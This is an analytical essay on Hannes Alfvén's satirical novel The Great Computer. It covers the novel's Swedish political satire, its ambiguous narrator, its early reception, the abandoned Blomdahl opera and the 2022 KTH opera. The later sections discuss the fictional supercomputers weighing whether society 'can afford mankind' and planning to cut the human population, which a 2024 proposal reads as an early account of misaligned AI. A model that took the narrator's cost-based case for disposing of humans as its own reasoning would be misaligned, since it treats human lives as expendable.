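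The survivors blame bureaucrats for the Disaster on thin evidence. Nobody ever proved the charge, though SF Encyclopedia accepts their verdict and attributes the Disaster to human intervention. The survivors also overlook that they taught themselves the lost skills and repaired the computers, which could not have restarted on their own.

### How Swedish the satire is

Triple Canopy calls the book's suspicion of politicians and bureaucrats "firmly rooted in 1960s Sweden", and its joke about school reform is certainly Swedish. In the narrator's history, the old "crammer-school" gives way to the unity school, then the basic school and then the nullity school. Only the last reform is invented. Swedish children had long gone to different kinds of school, with some leaving elementary school for an academic one after a few years. During the 1950s the authorities tried out the unity school (*enhetsskola*),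 a nine-year school for everyone. The basic school (*grundskola*) followed in 1962.

An article in Svensk Tidskrift that is critical of the reform describes the trials. In the seventh and eighth years, pupils could choose five hours of their weekly lessons, which mostly meant either German or practical subjects. In the ninth year they divided into general, academic and vocational streams. The schools soon had trouble with classes of pupils who had not chosen the academic subjects. According to the article, nobody completed or evaluated the trials, so it is hard to know whether the unity school could have become a good one. If this is right, the reformers had moved on before they understood what they had done, as the theorem would predict.

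Alfvén's nullity school extends free choice from five hours to the whole week. The real reform gave most children more schooling, so he was mocking the reformers' language more than their results. His teaching machines were also topical. Dodillet and Lundin, in *1960-talets utbildningspolitiska systemskifte* ("the 1960s system shift in education policy"), date an era of "educational technology" in Sweden from the early 1960s. Swedes then began to speak of an "education system" and to argue that teaching should aim at goals set in advance.

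The crowned Government Machine also suits Sweden, where ministers still presented their decisions to the king in council and sent bills to parliament in his name. The narrator mentions a government that rallies round the monarchy although its party programme demands a republic. The English translation calls this government liberal, but the description was true of the Swedish Social Democrats. Walford translates *Den Fullständiga Frihetsdemokratin*, the original name quoted by Ilshammar, literally as the Complete Freedom Democracy. The English loses a likely echo of *socialdemokratin*, the everyday word for the governing party and its movement.

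The narrator nevertheless insists that every country develops in the same way, because technology is the same everywhere. Only the names of their political systems differ. Some countries have a Complete Freedom People's Democracy, and others a Complete Freedom Social Democracy, a Complete Freedom Republican Democracy or "His Majesty's Complete Freedom Democracy". The first name makes fun of the communist states, while the second and the last could both describe Sweden.

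Some Swedes shared the view that the problem was international. Von Schwerin thought that rule by experts had attracted the most attention in Britain, the United States and France, and that Sweden had not yet had a real debate about it. His main example was Jean-Luc Godard's French film *Alphaville* (1965), in which a giant computer governs a city and the technicians behind it are logical and boring rather than evil. He feared that Swedish democracy might become an empty decoration on a similar society. Alfvén's gilded machine fits that description.

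The claim that all countries develop alike was awkward for politicians who believed in a special Swedish path. When Olof Palme, the prime minister, announced the working group on the future in December 1970, he warned that Sweden would otherwise come to depend on visions of the future foreign to Swedish values. Andersson also shows that planners in different countries had much in common by then. From the mid-1960s, most national administrations began to study the future, and East and West competed over who had the more sophisticated planning models.

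Countries responded to computers differently, though. The West German state of Hesse passed a data law in 1970 that covered only the state's own records, while Sweden's act of 1973 required special permission for computerized personal registers. Those were political choices, but Ilshammar found that nearly all the people who made the Swedish one presented the act as an unavoidable consequence of technical development.

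## How the book mixes comedy with warning, and how readers took it

*The Great Computer* is narrated by a historian who is pleased with how things turned out. Alfvén gives the narrator the calm tone of an official report, full of "fortunately" and "of course", and never interrupts to object, leaving readers to notice what is wrong. The narrator describes the health factory, whose raw material is patients, in this way, and also the neurototal, a nerve implant. Some people fear that the implant will lead to "thought censorship", in Naomi Walford's 1968 translation. The narrator calls this utter nonsense, admitting that advertisers and propagandists could misuse the device but pointing out that they have always misused people's eyes and ears.

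The narrator's arguments often start from something true. When people abandon the big cities, somebody proposes to clear them away with nuclear bombs, and the narrator adds in brackets that the bomb "was originally designed for this purpose". This is correct, and it is horrible only because the narrator mentions it as a technical convenience.

### Why anyone built cities

Alfvén's narrator calmly accepts the strangest things about the future, but in the chapter on big cities, the existence of cities in 1966 is a complete mystery. Future historians know when people built, repaired and abandoned almost every building. They have read the city councils' resolutions and studied the planners' psychology, but they still cannot say why cities existed. They reject the mystics' view that people built cities as a gloomy background for the first computer, since one city would have been enough.

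Supporters of the ignorance theory take the old documents literally. People said they wanted to work in a city, so they must have believed it was good for them. They may have needed to be near their meetings, but cities kept growing after the telephone arrived. Trade may have been easier there, but the historians see no sense in carrying goods into a city, selling them and carrying them out again. Shops also needed parking space above all, and it was very hard to find. Supporters of the theory conclude that people were stupid. Their opponents reply that the leaders' speeches show "eminent wisdom, astuteness, and foresight". To them it "seems preposterous" that most of what these leaders did had the opposite of the intended effect, as the theory implies.

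In The Great Computer, the termite theory holds that people built cities because they wanted to live in harmony with nature and copied its most successful builders. Car exhaust may have regulated a city as scents regulate a termite colony. Supporters of the pyramid theory have calculated that, relative to what each culture could manage, the cities and the Egyptian pyramids are almost exactly equal heaps of stone. They infer an unconscious urge to collect stone, which people disguise with religious or practical excuses. The Great Computer also suggests that sitting in a metal box and turning a wheel may have been a form of religious contemplation, and adds that drivers in traffic jams certainly called on divine powers.

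Alfvén is making fun of scholars who know their subject in detail but miss its point. He also makes the puzzle harder than it is by having his historians forget that most of the goods stay in the city, where the buyers live. But the traffic noise and fumes in the book were real, and readers in 1966 could have experienced them on their way to work. The narrator describes how organizers once repaired all the cars in an abandoned street, filled their tanks and let tourists sit in them for "a day in the big city". When the engines started, the tourists panicked, and medical tests showed that normal people could stand such conditions only briefly.

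The ignorance theory is probably closest to Alfvén's own view, since measures in his book so often backfire. The historians in the book long preferred explanations involving termites and pyramids because they could not believe that people who spoke so wisely had governed so badly.

### The birth of the first computer

The first computer starts up during a world war, in a small laboratory that some say was "an old converted stable". A few men in white coats watch its signal lights, which flash like stars. Historians later call them "wise men". Artists love to paint the scene with a mushroom cloud behind it.

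The book's calendar begins with the first computer's first signals, which researchers have dated to the nearest microsecond. Years are B.C., "Before Computer", or A.D., "After Data". But the laboratory clock seems to have been slightly wrong, so the computer actually started six microseconds B.C. Alfvén is alluding to the fact that historians usually date the birth of Jesus to between 6 and 4 B.C.

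Researchers from another laboratory claim their machine came first, six months B.C. After a bitter debate they admit their mistake, and their machine receives the title "predecessor of the computer". John the Baptist, the forerunner in the Gospels, is about six months older than Jesus and denies being the Messiah.

The "Computer Jesus" joke has puzzled at least one modern reader, the reviewer at Schlock Value, who found it out of place and thought the play on Christianity never came up again. The book does return to it, though less openly. The computers "multiplied and replenished the earth", as God tells people to do in Genesis. When one of them beats a hundred accountants at arithmetic, "all were amazed", like the crowds who see a miracle. Nobody in the book uses the word "factory" for the places where computers originate.

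The narrator is amused by people of earlier times who refused to believe that humans descended from apes, and a few lines later explains that historians never say engineers "constructed" the first computer, because that would offend people who prefer to speak of its birth. By treating the computer as something holier than an invention, the people in the book have made it difficult for themselves to criticize it, improve it or stop using it.

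### Where the jokes stop

The joking stops when the network fails. Teletotal goes silent, then comes back with confused pictures and reports of late deliveries. People order food for the day and receive the normal acknowledgement, but no food arrives. Then the light blinks and goes out, and nothing happens when they keep pressing their buttons.

The narrator has an excuse for every death in the earlier chapters, but offers none in the account of the Disaster. Hungry people loot what they can, epidemics break out, and the conveyor belts in the health factories stand still. Within a year most of humanity has died of hunger and privation, and the narrator calls it "utter disaster". Schlock Value estimates that this section takes up only about ten of the book's 120 pages, but Alfvén needs the change of tone. Without it, a reader could enjoy the whole book as a series of absurd inventions without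 thinking of anyone being hurt by them.

The narrator then describes the recovery of nature with feeling, calling man "more devastating than locusts". The lakes clear, and the stars become visible now that the electric lights are out. The comedy returns in the same passage, when the narrator notes that grass has ruined the old highways for bowling. In the next chapter, the narrator calls the loss of most of humanity "a great advantage" in some ways, because the survivors have more room. The tone is as cheerful as before, but it is harder to laugh at after the account of the famine.

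### Human or computer?

The narrator never reveals whether a person or a machine is writing. In a 2011 essay for Triple Canopy, Anna Lundh thinks the ending makes it obvious that the narrator is a computer. The historian behind the Manifund proposal assumes so too. SF Encyclopedia attributes the history to a computer "or perhaps" a human.

The text gives some reasons to think the narrator is human and others to think it is a computer. The narrator says "we" about society but "they" about both computers and human beings. Some remarks sound human. The narrator writes that "all of us when touring" have seen the ruined cities and tried to imagine living in one of their little cells, and has no idea what the supercomputers will decide about mankind. But an ordinary computer might not know either, and a machine trained on old histories could have learned to write like a tourist. Other remarks sound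 more like a computer's. The narrator judges every stage of evolution by how close it came to the computer, and considers it man's true greatness to have understood that the computer was evolution's purpose, though a person who grew up in this society might well think the same.

The best evidence that the narrator is a computer comes from outside the book. In 1967 and 1968, Alfvén and his daughter Inger outlined the text of an opera based on it. One column of their outline, headed "Olof Johannesson", was for a narrator with a synthetic voice that would sound "unreal" and "unengaged". The outline shows that Alfvén was happy to have a computer tell the story on stage, but not that he had this in mind when he wrote the novel.

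Alfvén seems to have enjoyed the uncertainty about whether the narrator is a human or a computer. In a chapter on computer art, the narrator says it became difficult to tell whether a person or a computer had written a historical thesis. The same chapter describes PSC circuits, a fictional type of circuit that gives the human brain its judgment and initiative. Engineers copy them into computers, and the machines with the most PSC circuits write the most "profound" works but are also unreliable. If the narrator is one of those machines, its PSC circuits would explain why it is unreliable.

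Because the narrator is a computer, the book reads as a history written by the victors. Its praise of progress is self-interested, or perhaps just ignorant, since a machine may not understand why anyone would object to a conveyor belt for the sick. The ending becomes sinister because the narrator's own kind is deciding what to do with humans.

If the narrator is human, the book is stranger and sadder. He is a historian who cheerfully explains that people like himself are parasites and that their removal is under study. He may be too frightened to write anything else, or he may mean every word. If he means it, the machines' victory is more complete, since they don't need to write their own propaganda. A human narrator also makes the satire sharper, because its target is people's readiness to adopt the machines' standards. Alfvén leaves open whether the narrator is a human or a machine, and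 it is troubling that the same sentences would suit either.

### Whether society can afford mankind

The narrator argues that people have nothing to fear from computers. The human brain developed as a weapon, so people who gain power use it to get more. Computers began as problem-solvers and have only ever needed electricity and maintenance. Nobody has yet located the brain circuits that produce the lust for power, but computers seem to lack them, so the narrator considers computers morally superior to people.

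By the last chapter, the computers no longer need people, yet huge factories still run solely to keep humans comfortable. Supercomputers are therefore studying what to do with people. The narrator expects them to at least reduce the human population, but wonders how quickly they will do it, whether they will keep a human colony, and how large it would be.

People kept a fraction of their horses after the internal combustion engine arrived, and the narrator reassures readers that computers will surely show humans at least as much consideration, because the computers' sense of tradition is too strong for anything more drastic. But in this society tradition has mostly preserved things as exhibits, such as the dead cities full of scrapped cars and the gilded shell of the Government Machine.

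People might also be useful as insurance, since they rebuilt everything after the Great Disaster. They might instead be a security risk, but the narrator dismisses this worry because people think too slowly to revolt successfully and in any case feel "the deepest gratitude" to the computers.

The narrator says that no earlier society has had a better claim to be called a "welfare state", but that wealth is no excuse for waste, and only strict economy can make a society worthy of its prosperity. The narrator concludes that it is necessary on economic grounds too to ask "whether our society can afford mankind", much as a finance minister might ask about a railway line. Nobody in the book asks who the wealth is for. The argument doesn't depend on hatred or ambition, only on the rule that everything must justify its cost, which people themselves had applied to factory workers, doctors and governments.

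The decision may take a long time, or it may come "within the next few microseconds". In the book's earlier discussion of the calendar, six microseconds were only a harmless curiosity.

The book ends with the sentence "We shall all live happily ever after." This is a fairy-tale ending, and Alfvén's Swedish title calls the book a *saga*, a tale. Fairy tales use the past tense because the danger is over and the storyteller knows what happened, but Alfvén's historian uses the future tense, having just admitted that nobody knows the outcome. It is also unclear whether "we" includes humans, since the sentence could still come true for the computers if they decide against mankind.

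### First readers and an unfinished opera

The book was an immediate success in Sweden. Triple Canopy quotes two critics who noticed the impersonal voice that the humor depends on. One, writing before Alfvén's name came out, suggested that an author with such wide knowledge and faultless logic must have been generated in a computer laboratory. The other compared the style to a company's annual report. In the United States, Harvey Gardner reviewed the novel for *The New York Times* without knowing that Olof Johannesson was Alfvén, and the journalist Werner Wiskari wrote in to correct him.

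Award Books apparently doubted that a novel that reads like an annual report would sell. It advertised a "nightmare battle" that never takes place, and on the back of its 1969 paperback it suggested that the breakdown might have been "a plot devised by the computers themselves". None of the historians in the novel proposes that theory, and the breakdown cuts off the computers' electricity too.

The composer Karl-Birger Blomdahl read the book around the time he was recovering from a heart attack in 1966 and wanted to turn it into an opera. Alfvén doubted that the future would work on stage, but Blomdahl persuaded him that the production would be abstract enough. They announced the opera in September 1967 at the Royal Institute of Technology (KTH). They had nothing to present yet, so they talked about how computers would free people from chores and eventually from thinking, as the book's narrator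 promises on the opening pages. Blomdahl added that he "would be pleased to be replaced by a supercomputer".

It is hard to tell how far Blomdahl was joking, but his plans were in the spirit of the book. A choir would sing scientific and technical phrases instead of arias, and recorded heartbeats from cardiac patients, including Blomdahl, would represent the diseases of civilization. Cosmic radiation would help control the tape recorders, so every performance would be different. He told Wiskari that love, hate and good were "out". In the summer of 1968 he told Alfvén that he was ready to start composing. He died of another heart attack that evening, which ended the project.

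### Later readings

In West Germany, the computer scientist and politician Klaus Brunnstein used the book in 1973 to start a public discussion about the future role of computers. He later strongly influenced German laws on data privacy and computer security, though it is unclear how much the novel had to do with that.

Lundh thinks the book is neither utopian nor dystopian, or both at once, because it treats technology as a natural result of evolution and takes no clear position on it. This describes the narrator better than the book. The narrator's neutral account of most of humanity starving does not make the book neutral, and the final question about the cost of mankind is absurd only if the reader rejects the narrator's values. Still, Lundh is right that Alfvén did not simply condemn the machines. He campaigned for disarmament, and the computers in his story abolish war.

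It may be more useful to sort the book's ideas one by one. Some have come true, such as wrist-worn communicators and meetings that people attend from home. Others, including the end of war, are still desirable. The rest are warnings or obvious satire. An invention can belong to more than one group. The minitotal, for example, calls an ambulance after an accident but also makes it impossible to hide from the police.

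The predictions became less funny as they came true. Schlock Value's reviewer responds to shopping from home with a sarcastic "How absurd!", but still laughs at the automatic voter. KTH now presents the story mainly as prophecy. *The Tale*, KTH's page about the opera it eventually staged, praises Alfvén's foresight and describes humankind as a step towards "a wise and all-knowing computer", much as his narrator might. The Nobel Prize Museum's *Space Waves and a Tale*, the text for a 2022 exhibition, does call the book a satire.

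The new opera, by Carl and Åsa Unander-Scharin, was a different work from Blomdahl's. It opened in December 2022 in KTH's old reactor hall, 25 metres underground. *The nuclear reactor that turned into an opera stage* (Andersson, 2023) describes five singers, named after chemical elements, who represent humanity, and a computer system called Computa, which narrates. Towards the end, robots play the instruments that people played at the beginning. Leif Handberg, who initiated the project, told Alexandra Andersson that a reader of the book cannot know whether the narrator is human. The opera removes that uncertainty by making the narrator a computer, but it keeps some of the comedy. Andersson noticed a feeling of doom in the hall, but also unexpected lines that made the audience laugh.

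The 2024 Manifund proposal describes the book as an early work on the risk that superintelligent machines pose to human survival. It calls Alfvén's computers "misaligned", not evil. In AI safety, a misaligned system is one that pursues goals other than the ones people want it to have. Johan Fredrikzon very probably wrote the proposal, since KTH lists a 2013 piece by him with the novel's title and a 2021 thesis on early digitalization, both of which match what the proposal's author says about himself.

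The last chapter supports Fredrikzon, because the computers there threaten people without any hostility. But he also traces the danger to a collapse of the bureaucratic system, which is a different problem. People die in the Great Disaster because the computers stop working, whereas at the end they are in danger because the computers work perfectly. Fredrikzon calls the book entertaining, but his seven reasons for republishing it do not include its humour. As a forecast, the final chapter discusses what machines might do, but as satire it is also about people who accepted the same reasoning as long as it applied to somebody else.

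Stanford University Press had expressed interest in Fredrikzon's edition by November 2024, but the book does not seem to have come out. The opera is due to return to the reactor hall on 17 September 2027.
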